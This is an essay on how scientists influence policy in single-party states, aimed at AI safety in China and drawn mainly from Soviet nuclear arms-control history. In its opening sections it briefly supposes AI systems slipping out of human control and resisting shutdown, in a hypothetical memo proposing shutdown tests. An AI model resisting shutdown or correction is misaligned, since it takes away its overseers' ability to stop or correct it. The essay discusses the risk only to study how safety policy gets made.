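# Can scientists and engineers move AI safety policy in authoritarian governments?

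## How scientists can influence a single-party government, and how to tell when they have

Scientists and engineers in single-party states, where one party holds power and no rival may legally compete for it, have long tried to change what their governments do about dangerous technology. In the Soviet Union, a single-party state until 1990, physicists argued with their leaders about nuclear tests and missile defences. In China, which is still a single-party state, specialists have advised on weapons, population growth, gene editing and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these advisers got what they asked for, many got nothing, and a few talked their leaders into policies that did lasting harm.

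The record matters for AI because China is one of the two leading countries in the field, so an international agreement on AI safety without it would restrain little. An agreement that includes China depends partly on what its leaders believe. Foreign diplomats can trade concessions, but they are badly placed to convince another government that a technical danger is real, especially a disputed one such as loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chinese researchers are better placed because they read about the same experiments as their foreign colleagues and work inside the system that would have to act.

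Mokry (2025), in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, found that Chinese foreign policy specialists' influence was greater when their institutions were closer to the party-state and when the leadership signalled more clearly that it wanted expert input. Specialists far from the party-state could still have influence when demand for advice was high, and well-connected ones could be ignored when it was low.

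### Communities of experts and levels of influence

A technical community consists of the scientists and engineers of a field, in universities, state institutes and companies, who know one another's work and share standards of evidence. They need not agree about politics, or even about which problems are urgent. An epistemic community is narrower. The usual definition comes from *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992), which describes it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests of what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy aim. Two AI researchers who accept the same test results but disagree about whether loss of control is a serious risk belong to the same technical community but not the same epistemic community.

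Either group may include a policy entrepreneur, someone who uses their time, reputation and contacts to get an idea adopted as policy. In a single-party state this is usually an insider, such as an institute director or senior academician, because outsiders have few contacts.

Haas expected officials to seek expert advice after failed policies, crises and events that upset their understanding of a problem. Experts should have the most influence when officials are regulating something for the first time and have no strong views about it. But Haas also described earlier research on informal networks of officials from different countries. As an issue grew more prominent, national leaders took charge of it and the networks faded. Leaders need advice on AI because it is new, but it is prominent enough for them to want to keep the decisions to themselves.

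"Influence" can mean several things, and much confusion in this area comes from treating evidence of one kind as proof of another. Suppose a professor in Beijing writes a memo urging that companies test whether their AI models resist shutdown. The lowest level of influence is being heard, which here means that a vice-minister reads the memo. The next is getting the issue onto the agenda, for example if the ministry sets up a working group on shutdown. Above that is shaping the text of a decision, so that a regulation includes a clause on shutdown tests because of the memo. The highest level is changing what the state or its companies do, so that companies run the tests and hold back models that fail.

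Any of these can happen without the one above it. A regulation may contain the professor's clause, but inspectors may never ask about it. Companies might also adopt the test without any rule because the professor taught half their engineers. A photograph of the professor next to a leader is evidence only of being heard. Mokry's cases concern the ideas and phrases that appear in official foreign policy statements, so they are evidence about the agenda and the text, but not about whether Chinese conduct abroad changed.

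### Why rulers want advice and fear it

Rulers need knowledgeable subordinates, but knowledge makes a subordinate more dangerous. "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models this problem formally. A ruler picks a deputy, the vizier, whom plotters may later approach. A capable vizier can judge which plots would succeed, and so knows when betrayal would benefit him. A mediocre one can't tell a strong plotter from a weak one, and has more reason to stay loyal. Rulers who feel vulnerable therefore choose mediocre viziers on purpose, and their governments perform worse as a result. Gehlbach, a political scientist, credits Egorov and Sonin with the first model of this trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. He and two co-authors are developing a successor in which the deputy can try to take the ruler's place.

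Rulers fear scientists less than they fear viziers, because a physicist will probably never lead a coup. But scientists have reputations the party did not give them, friends abroad, and the standing to say that a leader has a fact wrong. Soviet leaders responded with both favours and force. In 1934 the government barred the physicist Piotr Kapitza from returning to his laboratory in Cambridge. He then received the same expensive equipment from Britain and the unusual privilege of corresponding personally with Stalin. Kojevnikov (2013), in *Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity*, attributes both the privilege and the abuse to the extraordinary importance that Soviet politics gave to science.

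How much rulers trade competence for loyalty depends on an official's rank. According to *Public administration in authoritarian regimes*, a set of propositions for comparative research, rulers may judge lower-ranking officials by competence, while loyalty decides careers near the top. Technical advisers low in the hierarchy therefore have more room to be right, but fewer people at that level can act on their advice.

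The same work proposes that authoritarian governments collect more information than they need on threats they have already identified and too little on threats nobody has named yet, which matters for new technologies. Officials who fear bad news hide it, and people who sense what the leadership believes repeat it back. In *Policy knowledge production in de-democratizing contexts*, Krizsán, Jezierska and Sörbom (2025) found a similar pattern in the research on policy advice. Such governments control who may advise and on what terms, and the advisers who remain stop telling them unwelcome truths. If that is right, the leaders most in need of an independent warning are the least likely to get it, and a scientist with a warning has valuable information that nobody has requested.

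### Rival ministries and routes onto the agenda

Below the top leadership, a single-party government is less hierarchical than it looks. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described a system in which ministries and provinces of equal rank cannot give one another orders, so they make policy through long bargaining. Scholars call this fragmented authoritarianism. *Public administration in authoritarian regimes* quotes the political scientist David Lampton, who called such a bureaucracy "best understood as a bargaining, not a 'command', system".

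Rivalry between ministries can both help and hurt experts. A ministry that wants a larger role in AI needs arguments, and a respected researcher can supply them. But a competing ministry can block the researcher's proposal, or agree to it and then delay carrying it out. *Public administration in authoritarian regimes* raises the possibility that rulers encourage this rivalry so that nobody below them can coordinate a complex policy, which leaves the ruler as the only person able to settle disputes. An expert whose idea needs several ministries would then have to appeal to the ruler.

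Mokry observes that Xi Jinping's leadership of several central commissions, the party bodies that coordinate China's ministries, has reduced fragmentation and concentrated authority. The conditions under which experts take part have also changed, though not all in one direction. From 2013 to 2016, scholars had generous funding and fairly open debate. After a 2016 speech by Xi on political work in universities, the authorities tightened controls on travel, foreign collaboration and publication, and investigations and dismissals of scholars rose sharply from 2017. Over roughly the same years, the party was strengthening think tanks. Two regional institutes, in Shanghai and Guangdong, helped shape the government's case for reforming global economic governance, although their formal ties to the central government were weak. Mokry attributes this to the leadership having made clear that it wanted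 such work.

In 2008, the political scientist Wang Shaoguang sorted the ways issues reach Chinese leaders by who raises the issue and how much the public takes part.

| Who raises the issue | Little public involvement | Much public involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Closed door: leaders settle the matter among themselves | Mobilisation: leaders choose the issue, then rally the public behind it |
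| Advisers | Inside access: advisers send proposals upward and seek no public support | Reach-out: advisers go public to put pressure on leaders |
| Citizens | Outside access: citizens write to leaders | Popular pressure: public anger forces the issue onto the agenda |

Scientists mostly work by inside access. In principle they can also use reach-out, but to officials it looks like an attempt to organise people against the government, which is one of the worst impressions an adviser can make. Wang thought in 2008 that popular pressure was becoming more common, but the later tightening that Mokry describes has probably made the right-hand column harder for experts to use.

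Advocates adapt by presenting their cause as part of something the government already wants. *Public administration in authoritarian regimes* gives the example of Chinese gay rights groups, which largely gave up on grassroots mobilisation and worked with the state on AIDS services and counselling as part of its public health programme. An AI researcher worried about loss of control faces a similar choice of framing, but officials may adopt the framing without acting on the concern.

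### The paradox of state strength

*Nonprofit Environmental Organizations in World Politics* (1995) argues that groups with global environmental aims are more likely to succeed in countries where society dominates the state, because those countries are more open to outside views and offer more points of access. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista reached a nearly opposite conclusion the same year, with Soviet arms control as the main evidence. In a companion chapter, *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995), Evangelista pointed out that under older theories, the Soviet Union was one of the least likely places for outsiders to have any effect, and its security policy was the least likely subject.

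*The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) argues that a highly centralised state gives outsiders few ways to influence policy, but that once a willing leader adopts an idea, the apparatus below carries it out and opponents have few places to fight back. Without an independent legislature, courts or a free press to turn to, people with an idea have to reach the top leader or someone the leader listens to. The leader also has to be willing. Contacts between Soviet and Western specialists had almost no effect on foreign policy under Leonid Brezhnev but mattered a great deal under Mikhail Gorbachev. When the Soviet system loosened after 1989, disarmament campaigners could speak freely and approach whomever they liked, but so could supporters of nuclear testing and missile defence. The campaigners lost influence because the leader's agreement no longer settled the matter.

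The United States is an example of the looser arrangement. When American and Soviet scientists arranged to monitor nuclear tests together, most top US officials were unenthusiastic, but middle and lower-level staff applying standard rules made much of the decision. Export licences for sensitive equipment, which could easily have caused a dispute, went through rather smoothly, but visiting Soviet scientists had trouble getting visas. Evangelista attributes the difference to the structure of the two states.

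These two views conflict less than they seem to, because changing policy requires both access and follow-through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an idea in a centralised state has a 2% chance of reaching the leader, a 50% chance of adoption once there, and a 90% chance of execution after that, or 0.9% overall. In a looser state the figures might be 40%, 5% and 40%, or 0.8% overall. The odds are similar, but a campaigner would do better to concentrate on reaching the leader in the first state and to keep up steady pressure at many points in the second. The paradox concerns where the obstacles lie, and does not by itself show which kind of state is easier to change.

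Evangelista deduces in a note that, other things being equal, a state becoming more centralised should show the pattern in reverse, but no case backs this up. If he is right, Xi's concentration of authority has made it harder for a Chinese expert to get an idea in, and more valuable to succeed. There are two reasons for caution. First, Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, said in a quotation that opens the companion chapter that directives work only where people below share the centre's interests or obey out of fear. Ministries that bargain over everything else may also bargain over the leader's new idea. Second, the mechanism doesn't filter for quality, so a centralised state can carry out a confident scientist's bad idea as fast as a good one.

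### How to tell whether experts made the difference

Many readers doubted Evangelista's claims when a fuller version appeared as the book *Unarmed Forces*. The reviewer in Physics Today found the argument powerful but admitted that crediting scientists with moving Soviet policy invites accusations of revisionism, since officials in both superpowers tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. Doubt is the right starting point because, in a closed system, the people who know why a leader decided something seldom say, and those who do speak often want to improve their own reputations.

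Haas calls the methods for showing influence "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the community's members and their beliefs, traces what they did, shows their effect on decision makers at particular moments, identifies the credible outcomes that their influence ruled out, and looks for other explanations. In practice, this means making four checks.

Checking whether advice came before a decision is the simplest test of influence, but also the most likely to mislead. It rules out advice that came afterwards, but advice that came first may still have had no effect. In one of Mokry's cases, the scholar Wang Yiwei argued in 2016 that China should offer broadly applicable solutions to the world's problems, and from 2021 the government launched a series of global initiatives. That order is consistent with influence, but on Mokry's account the government had already begun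 to look beyond the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, after 2015, and scholars widened their focus in step with it. Scholars and officials may both have been considering the idea already.

Showing that an expert influenced a decision requires a documented path from one to the other: the expert's memo, the meeting, the leader's written comment and the later change to the draft. In China, much of this record consists of internal reports and written instructions that outsiders rarely see. Similar wording in the expert's advice and the policy is weak evidence of influence. It is much stronger evidence when the wording is unusual, because two people can independently write "strengthen risk management" but are unlikely to choose the same unusual threshold or make the same mistake.

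Most claims that scientists influenced a decision are vulnerable to rival explanations. Foreign pressure, an accident, cost or a power struggle might account for the decision, or the leader might have already decided and wanted a respected scientist's endorsement. A claim of influence therefore needs evidence that fits one explanation and not the other. For example, the American negotiator Paul Nitze thought Soviet leaders accepted foreign inspectors simply because they expected to learn more from inspections than the Americans would. Evangelista answered that the most significant Soviet concessions were unilateral and gave Moscow no inspections in return.

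In China, the most serious rival explanation for apparent expert influence is that experts echo the state. Ma, in *How Does an Authoritarian State Co-opt Its Social Scientists Studying Civil Society?*, examined 12,640 Chinese journal articles by 14,088 researchers, published between 1998 and 2018, and measured how closely their language followed the government's Five-Year Plans. Researchers at the centre of the co-author network kept close to the plans, while those who linked separate groups of scholars were more likely to pursue ideas that departed from them. Winning a grant made no clear difference to how closely an individual followed the plans, perhaps because state funding works through institutions. So the best-connected experts, whom foreigners are most likely to meet, may also be the most likely to repeat official views. But Chinese scholars help to write the Five-Year Plans, so some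 of the match Ma found could come from scholars influencing the state. Ma also studied social scientists working on a politically sensitive subject, and engineers may have more room to depart from official views.

Whether an expert mattered depends on what the government would have done without them, which is the hardest thing to establish. The best evidence is a real alternative that somebody was pushing at the time, such as a competing ministry's draft, or what the same government did on a similar issue where no expert community was active. Haas recommends comparing countries and organisations with and without such a community, and also the periods before and after it became active.

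Even careful studies of single cases can mislead about how often experts succeed, because historians are much more likely to learn about successes than failures. Suppose scientists in some country make 100 appeals to their leaders and 10 succeed. Successes leave treaties, medals and memoirs, so historians learn about 90% of them, or 9. Failures leave a letter in a closed archive, so historians learn about only 10% of the 90, which is also 9. Anyone who reads the histories would find 18 appeals, 9 of them successful, and conclude that scientists succeed half the time, when the true rate is 10%.

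The odds of success in the record equal the true odds multiplied by the recording rate for successes divided by the rate for failures. Here the true odds are 1 to 9 and the recording rates are 90% and 10%, so the recorded odds are 1 to 1, a 50% success rate. If historians were only three times as likely to learn of a success as of a failure, the record would show 25%. Nobody knows the real ratio of recording rates for the Soviet Union or China, so a success rate drawn from famous cases is close to worthless as a forecast.

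The bias can also make scientists look less influential than they are. When a leader takes an adviser's suggestion and announces it as the party's own, the adviser's influence may leave no public trace, while a scientist who protests openly and goes to prison becomes known around the world. If 10 of those 100 appeals succeeded, and historians learned of 10% of the successes and 90% of the failures, they would have a record of one success and 81 failures.

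Collecting more success stories does not fix this. *Rethinking epistemic communities twenty years later* (2012) criticizes much of the research for relying on single case studies and making few broad comparisons. Evangelista tried to do better in the book project by covering Soviet security policy from the 1950s onward. He included issues on which scientists were and were not active, moments when leaders were and were not open to change, and decisions that did and did not move towards restraint. This approach still can't recover an appeal that nobody wrote down, but it can show whether policy moved more often where scientists were pushing for change.

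## Soviet physicists and nuclear arms control, 1958 to 1991

Nuclear physicists tried to restrain the Soviet arms race under Nikita Khrushchev, Leonid Brezhnev and Mikhail Gorbachev. Their institutes, their training and many of their arguments stayed the same, so the three periods come close to the before-and-after comparison that Haas recommends. Under Khrushchev, they lost almost every argument until 1963. Under Brezhnev, they may have helped bring about one important treaty. Gorbachev took physicists as personal advisers, but a few months after he came to power his government approved missile-defence programmes of the kind they had advised against.

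Soviet physicists owed their standing to the bomb. In 1952, after the navy's newspaper had attacked "reactionary Einsteinism", eleven of them wrote to Lavrenty Beria, who ran the atomic project, that Soviet physics could not solve its main problems, which included nuclear weapons, without the theory of relativity. According to *"The Installation" and The Hydrogen Bomb*, a chapter of an online biography of Andrei Sakharov, the letter prevented a purge of physics, although Stalin's death three months later may have mattered as much. Sakharov was the youngest to sign. He had proposed the design of the hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953, and he entered the Academy of Sciences at 32 without ever joining the party.

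### Khrushchev and the fallout from nuclear tests

In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the atomic project, asked Sakharov for an article against the American "clean bomb", a hydrogen bomb that would leave less radioactive debris. According to *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, an online history from the American Institute of Physics, Sakharov took the request as more than a propaganda exercise. He set out to calculate how many people any megaton explosion in the atmosphere, clean or not, would eventually harm.

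*Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (Sakharov, 1990), a reprint of a paper first published in a Soviet journal in June 1958, calculates the radiation dose from the carbon-14 that nuclear explosions produce. A one-megaton explosion releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons. Nitrogen in the air captures them and turns into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that lasts for thousands of years and enters living things along with ordinary carbon. Cosmic rays have always made carbon-14 in the same way, so Sakharov could calculate the dose without tracing the carbon's path through the oceans and the food chain. Physicists already knew how fast cosmic rays made carbon-14 and how radioactive it made the carbon in living things. From these two figures, he worked out that a megaton would eventually cause about 4.5 million decays in every gram of that carbon.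 This would give the human body a dose of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgen, summed over all the generations that would live while the carbon-14 decayed.

He then needed to know how much harm such a dose does. About 2% of children were born with hereditary diseases, and he took 5% of those cases to come from natural radiation, of which a person receives about 10 roentgens in 60 years. That gives 0.02 × 0.05 ÷ 10, or one case for every 10,000 people who receive one roentgen. With a future population of 30 billion, the hereditary cases came to:

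30 billion × 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 2,200 per megaton

Sakharov tripled this figure to include cancer and other illnesses, which gave 6,600, and added another 50% for radioactive strontium and caesium. The total was about 10,000 victims per megaton, or 500,000 for the 50 megatons he believed the nuclear powers had already exploded.

The estimated number of victims depends on the assumption that radiation does harm in proportion to the dose, however small. At the existing rate of testing, nobody would receive more than one roentgen, a tenth of the natural lifetime dose, but under this assumption a tiny risk to billions of people over hundreds of generations produces a great many victims. If radiation were harmless below some threshold, the estimate could fall to almost zero.

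Radiation scientists still use this assumption as their standard. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2022) rechecked the estimate in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. He found that Sakharov had assumed too many future people and too low a risk of cancer, but that the errors roughly cancelled out. For the 440 megatons that all countries exploded in the atmosphere up to 1980, Sakharov's method gives about 3 million serious illnesses from carbon-14, and current figures give between 1.3 million and 5.2 million. No one will be able to tell these cases from the far larger number with other causes. Sakharov thought testing was wrong partly because no one could trace a particular death to it, so no one could punish the crime.

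Sakharov's paper at first supported a policy that Khrushchev had already adopted. Khrushchev had announced on 31 March 1958 that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons if the other nuclear powers did. He then personally approved a popular version of Sakharov's argument for a magazine that the government distributed abroad and Soviet readers could not get.

The argument was no longer useful once the policy changed. The United States and Britain said they would finish their planned tests before negotiating, and Khrushchev ordered his scientists to prepare to resume testing. In September Sakharov took Kurchatov a plan for avoiding this, which he later described in his memoirs. He proposed that the Soviet Union wait a year, since the Americans and British had said a year was all they needed. Meanwhile, designers would rework the devices due for testing so that the military could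 deploy them untested. He also wanted the government to drop its doctrine that every weapon needed a test, and to fund computers and laboratory methods that could replace explosions.

The plan accepted the government's aim of a reliable arsenal and offered a way to achieve it without tests. Kurchatov agreed with it and flew to Crimea, where Khrushchev was on holiday, but Khrushchev rejected it. Sakharov had thought only Kurchatov had any chance of persuading Khrushchev, and he later heard that Khrushchev never trusted Kurchatov again. Soviet tests resumed on 30 September. All three nuclear powers stopped testing that November, but only after finishing their planned series.

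The pause lasted until 1961. On 10 July Khrushchev told a Kremlin meeting of weapons scientists that tests would start again. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would help the Americans improve their weapons and would irreparably damage the disarmament talks. No one else at the meeting openly objected. Over dinner Khrushchev lectured Sakharov for half an hour, saying that scientists should make and test their bombs and "leave politics to us".

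Sakharov obeyed and led the design of the most powerful bomb ever exploded. He had no say in whether the state tested, but he had some freedom to change how it did. The device could have yielded more than 100 megatons, and he decided to halve that to limit the fallout. By his own 1958 figures, the decision spared about 300,000 future victims of carbon-14.

In 1962 Sakharov lost a much smaller argument, over government plans to test two nearly identical warheads from rival design bureaus. He offered to withdraw his own bureau's device. The other bureau's warhead worked when it was tested on 25 September, but it was heavier than Sakharov's, which the military considered a serious fault, and preparations for the second test went ahead. Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev to no effect, and Yefim Slavsky, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, secretly brought the test forward by several hours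 so that Sakharov could not interfere. Khrushchev did not cancel the test even though he respected Sakharov personally. He had pinned a third Hero of Socialist Labour medal on him that same year and, according to AIP's *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker*, went on calling him "a moral crystal among scientists" even after their later clashes.

Talks on a complete test ban had stalled over how to check for underground tests. In the spring of 1963 Viktor Adamsky, who worked under Sakharov, suggested banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which would restrict the weapons builders much less. Other countries could detect explosions there without sending inspectors, and these were the tests that spread fallout around the world. President Eisenhower had suggested starting with the atmosphere some years earlier, and Khrushchev had rejected the idea. Adamsky put the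 case to Khrushchev in a memo, and Sakharov used his connections to get it to him quickly. Khrushchev proposed the partial ban on 2 July, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August.

AIP credits Sakharov with convincing the leadership. He and Adamsky certainly had a proposal in front of Khrushchev at the right moment, and it matches the offer Khrushchev made. But the Cuban missile crisis the previous October had frightened both governments, protests against fallout had spread around the world, and the idea was originally American. The main evidence that Soviet leaders acted on the physicists' advice is Sakharov's memoirs. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, an edited collection of declassified American documents, Burr and Montford (2003) stress that pressure on both sides to keep testing shaped the treaty. The exemption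 for underground tests suited weapons laboratories in both countries. The physicists probably made agreement quicker and easier, but none of these accounts establishes that Khrushchev would have refused without them.

During the delay, between 1958 and 1962, the nuclear powers exploded about 314 megatons in the atmosphere, more than three times their previous total. Three-quarters of it was Soviet. At 10,000 victims per megaton, 314 megatons amounts to about 3 million victims.

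### Brezhnev and the treaty on missile defences

The Soviet government barred Sakharov from the Pugwash conferences because of his secret work. At these conferences, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss nuclear weapons. The first took place in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, with 22 scientists, four of them Soviet. The conferences were a form of track 2 diplomacy, meaning talks among non-officials. The Soviet delegates knew fewer secrets than a bomb designer like Sakharov, but many had personal ties to political leaders or worked under people who did.

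The most important thing Soviet physicists took home was an argument against missile defences. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) to shoot down incoming warheads. American scientists had come to think these seemingly harmless weapons were dangerous. If one country can shoot down missiles, its rival's cheapest response is to build more missiles, so defences speed up the arms race. Defences also make each side afraid to wait in a crisis, because whoever attacks first then has to stop only the weaker retaliation of a damaged enemy.

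Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected this reasoning when President Johnson and his defence secretary presented it at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. He argued that missile defences protected people. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty with the United States, which allowed each country only two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field. In 1974 they cut this to one site each.

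Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, tested how much of the change was due to scientists, working mostly from Evangelista's book. The Americans came to the conferences with the idea already formed and tried to persuade their Soviet colleagues. There is good evidence that they succeeded. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical, but later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans, he was much more sympathetic. Two American scientists who met him both before and after his views shifted attributed the shift to those meetings.

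Much of the persuasion happened outside the main conferences, in private visits and a confidential Soviet-American study group on arms control and disarmament. Kubbig (1998) describes the Pugwash scientists as icebreakers but also found that the conferences had limits. The conferences made the smaller meetings possible, because scientists from the two countries had almost no other way to get to know one another. Rani thinks Soviet scientists would probably not have changed their minds without this contact. Some Soviet specialists came to oppose ABMs just by reading American debates, but they were unusually independent thinkers. The argument against ABMs was also foreign to Soviet strategy at the time, since the armed forces were still preparing to strike first if an American attack looked imminent.

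It is harder to show that the scientists then changed their leaders' minds. They had the opportunity, but there is very little record of anyone using it. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists the private nature of the conferences among the obstacles to research. When Soviet officials began repeating the American case against ABMs, they may have believed it or wanted to signal that they were ready to negotiate. They could also have heard it from American officials, since the US government had by then adopted the scientists' argument as its negotiating position.

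Détente and technical failure are the strongest rival explanations. Brezhnev and Kosygin badly wanted an arms agreement to improve relations with Washington. Rani doubts that they would have given up a weapon they thought effective and desirable just to improve relations, so much depends on what their technical advisers told them. If all the advisers thought missile defence was hopeless, the leaders gave up nothing of value and would have signed without hearing from any Pugwash scientist. If some advisers were still optimistic, as Evangelista believes, the leaders needed a reason to limit a weapon that might work, which the scientists could offer. Rani considers the two possibilities about equally likely.

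The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the missile defences the Soviet Union deployed, but its research continued. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, a study of Soviet documents by Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reports that the government funded an extensive programme of laser weapons for missile defence until it failed in 1978. That same year the government approved a new system for the Moscow region and a successor to protect other administrative centres and military sites. These decisions count against two simple explanations of why it accepted the treaty, that missile defence cost too much or that its leaders had come to see defences as dangerous in themselves, since either would presumably have led it to stop developing them.

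Participants have tended to give the scientists more credit. In *Arms control physics* (Physics Today, 1989), von Hippel credits the Soviet physicists' change of position with contributing to the treaty. Rani eventually came to a similar view, that Pugwash was not necessary for an agreement but probably made the Soviet side more willing to propose strict limits. Even by Evangelista's account, the treaty was an exception for the Brezhnev years.

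### Gorbachev and the seismic stations

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for missile defences based partly in space, which critics called Star Wars. Soviet physicists who had accepted the American case against missile defence wondered whether the Americans still believed it. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, organised the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. The committee wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, chaired by von Hippel, to ask whether it still opposed missile defence. The federation replied that it did, and its leaders went to Moscow that November.

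The visitors did not know that Velikhov was already advising Gorbachev, then a rising member of the leadership. In December 1984 the party's Central Committee sent Velikhov to Britain with Gorbachev, and three months later Gorbachev was running the country. Neither Sakharov nor the Pugwash delegates had had this kind of access.

The fullest accounts of what followed are *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) and *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013). Roald Sagdeev ran the Soviet Space Research Institute and took over the committee from Velikhov. Thomas Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. All three men took part in much of what they describe and would naturally like to think that it mattered.

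On 30 July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He extended the halt several times, until February 1987, although the United States never joined it. The Physics Today reviewer of Evangelista's book thought scientists and other campaigners were at least partly responsible for the decision. It may also be true, as Reagan's officials said, that the Soviet Union could easily stop because it had just deployed a new generation of warheads.

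American officials also objected that nobody could verify a ban on underground tests, which the 1963 treaty had not covered. Opponents of a ban claimed that Soviet engineers could weaken the seismic signal 300-fold by setting off bombs in huge, deep caverns. If so, a 30-kiloton test would look roughly like a 100-ton one, and might be mistaken for a mining blast or go unnoticed among small earthquakes.

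The claim has a basis in physics. In a large enough cavern, the space around the bomb cushions the blast, so the rock sends out weaker waves. But seismologists usually studied slow vibrations, which dominate the signal from earthquakes. A large earthquake releases most of its energy slowly as a fault slips. An explosion lasts a fraction of a second, so a larger share of its energy goes into rapid vibrations. Filtering out the slow vibrations therefore weakens the earthquake's signal more than the explosion's, making the explosion easier to detect. Caverns also muffle rapid vibrations less than slow ones. However, rapid vibrations weaken faster as they travel, so the instruments work best close to the test site.

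In July 1986 von Hippel showed Gorbachev a good illustration of this in person. On 14 September 1979 seismometers in Norway had recorded a magnitude-5.8 earthquake near the Aleutian Islands. Between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz (vibrations per second), only the earthquake is visible in the recording. Between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz there is also a sharp spike from a half-kiloton explosion 4,000 kilometres away at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. A country that hid a small test behind a large earthquake could therefore still be caught. The recording did not involve a cavern, so it answered that part of the American claim only indirectly.

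Von Hippel described the explosion as 500 tons of chemical explosive, while von Hippel and colleagues call it a nuclear test. The difference does not affect how well the seismometers worked, but it shows that even careful participants' memories need checking against documents.

The idea of putting instruments near the test site came up in October 1985, when Velikhov met von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen. Velikhov suggested that, since the American government was not interested, perhaps a private group could check that the Soviet Union had stopped testing. Von Hippel helped bring three candidates to a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. The US Geological Survey was unlikely to get permission from the Reagan administration, and an international group of parliamentarians would take part only if the United States also stopped testing, which left the NRDC. Velikhov sought government approval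 over a weekend and signed an agreement, and on 9 July American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment.

Gorbachev asked Velikhov to brief the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, and many of its members disliked such one-sided openness. Afterwards Gorbachev wondered aloud whether the project should go ahead. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had apologised and pointed out that the Americans were already there. The story is Velikhov's own account of his role, but if it is accurate, it is the best evidence from the 1980s that a scientist made a difference, because senior officials wanted a different outcome and Velikhov had acted so quickly that choosing one would have been awkward.

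The scientists set up three stations around the test site and put the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from noise at the surface. The Soviet Union was not testing at the time, so there were no secret tests to detect. The scientists set off chemical explosions nearby to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which anyone monitoring a future ban would need to know.

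The political effect was greatest in Washington. Congressman Edward Markey showed the House of Representatives the first recording from the stations, and in August 1986 the House voted for a halt to tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Supporters needed another six years to get a moratorium into law, whereas opening the Soviet test site had taken two months because it needed only one man's consent, much as the paradox of state strength would suggest. The last Soviet test took place in October 1990 and the last American one in September 1992. The treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996. It has still not entered into force, but every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998, according to von Hippel and colleagues.

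### The Soviet answer to Star Wars

Soviet physicists gave consistent technical advice about SDI. In 1983 Velikhov led an official commission that concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The following year Sagdeev and Andrei Kokoshin, a military analyst, led a study for the Committee of Soviet Scientists. It recommended an "asymmetric response" in which the Soviet Union would develop countermeasures, which would be far cheaper and more effective than building a similar missile defence of its own. In September 1985 Gorbachev told *Time* magazine that missile defence was "sheer fantasy". Over the next two years, according to von Hippel, the Soviet Union phased out most of the missile-defence programmes that Gorbachev had inherited.

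Gorbachev's government gave Soviet missile-defence and space-weapon projects a new start in 1985, after Velikhov's commission and Sagdeev's study group had both reported. According to Podvig, who used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry at the Central Committee, the leadership approved two large packages of these projects on 15 July, two weeks before the announcement of the testing halt. D-20 covered ground-based defences, and SK-1000 covered space weapons and anti-satellite weapons. The packages were meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union decided to build a layered defence. Many of the projects were older ones under a new heading, and the decision did not commit anyone to deploy them.

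The design bureaus won because only they had a detailed programme. The officials who approved weapons projects did not normally consider whether a weapon would make nuclear war more likely, and in 1985 the politicians who worried about this had no alternative plan to propose. Podvig also thinks the sceptical studies may have helped the industry, because they recommended further research on beam weapons.

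The Soviet scientists who told Gorbachev not to copy SDI had also given him another reason to fear it. The historian Peter Westwick (2008) points out in *The strategic offense initiative?* that Soviet leaders feared beam weapons in orbit could strike targets on the ground almost instantly. The 1984 report from Sagdeev and Kokoshin's group had a chapter on this danger and described such weapons as especially effective in a first strike. American physicists who studied the question in 1986 concluded that the weapons were feasible but much less effective than nuclear ones.

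Soviet policy then changed, as the history of the Skif-DM spacecraft shows. Skif-DM was part of a programme to attack satellites with lasers from orbit, and the July 1985 decision called for an early test flight. After Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree on limits to SDI at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, a test of space weapons seemed likely to help the Americans. In February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments most like weapons tests. The Politburo allowed the launch only at the last moment, and a guidance error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. By September work on its successor had stopped.

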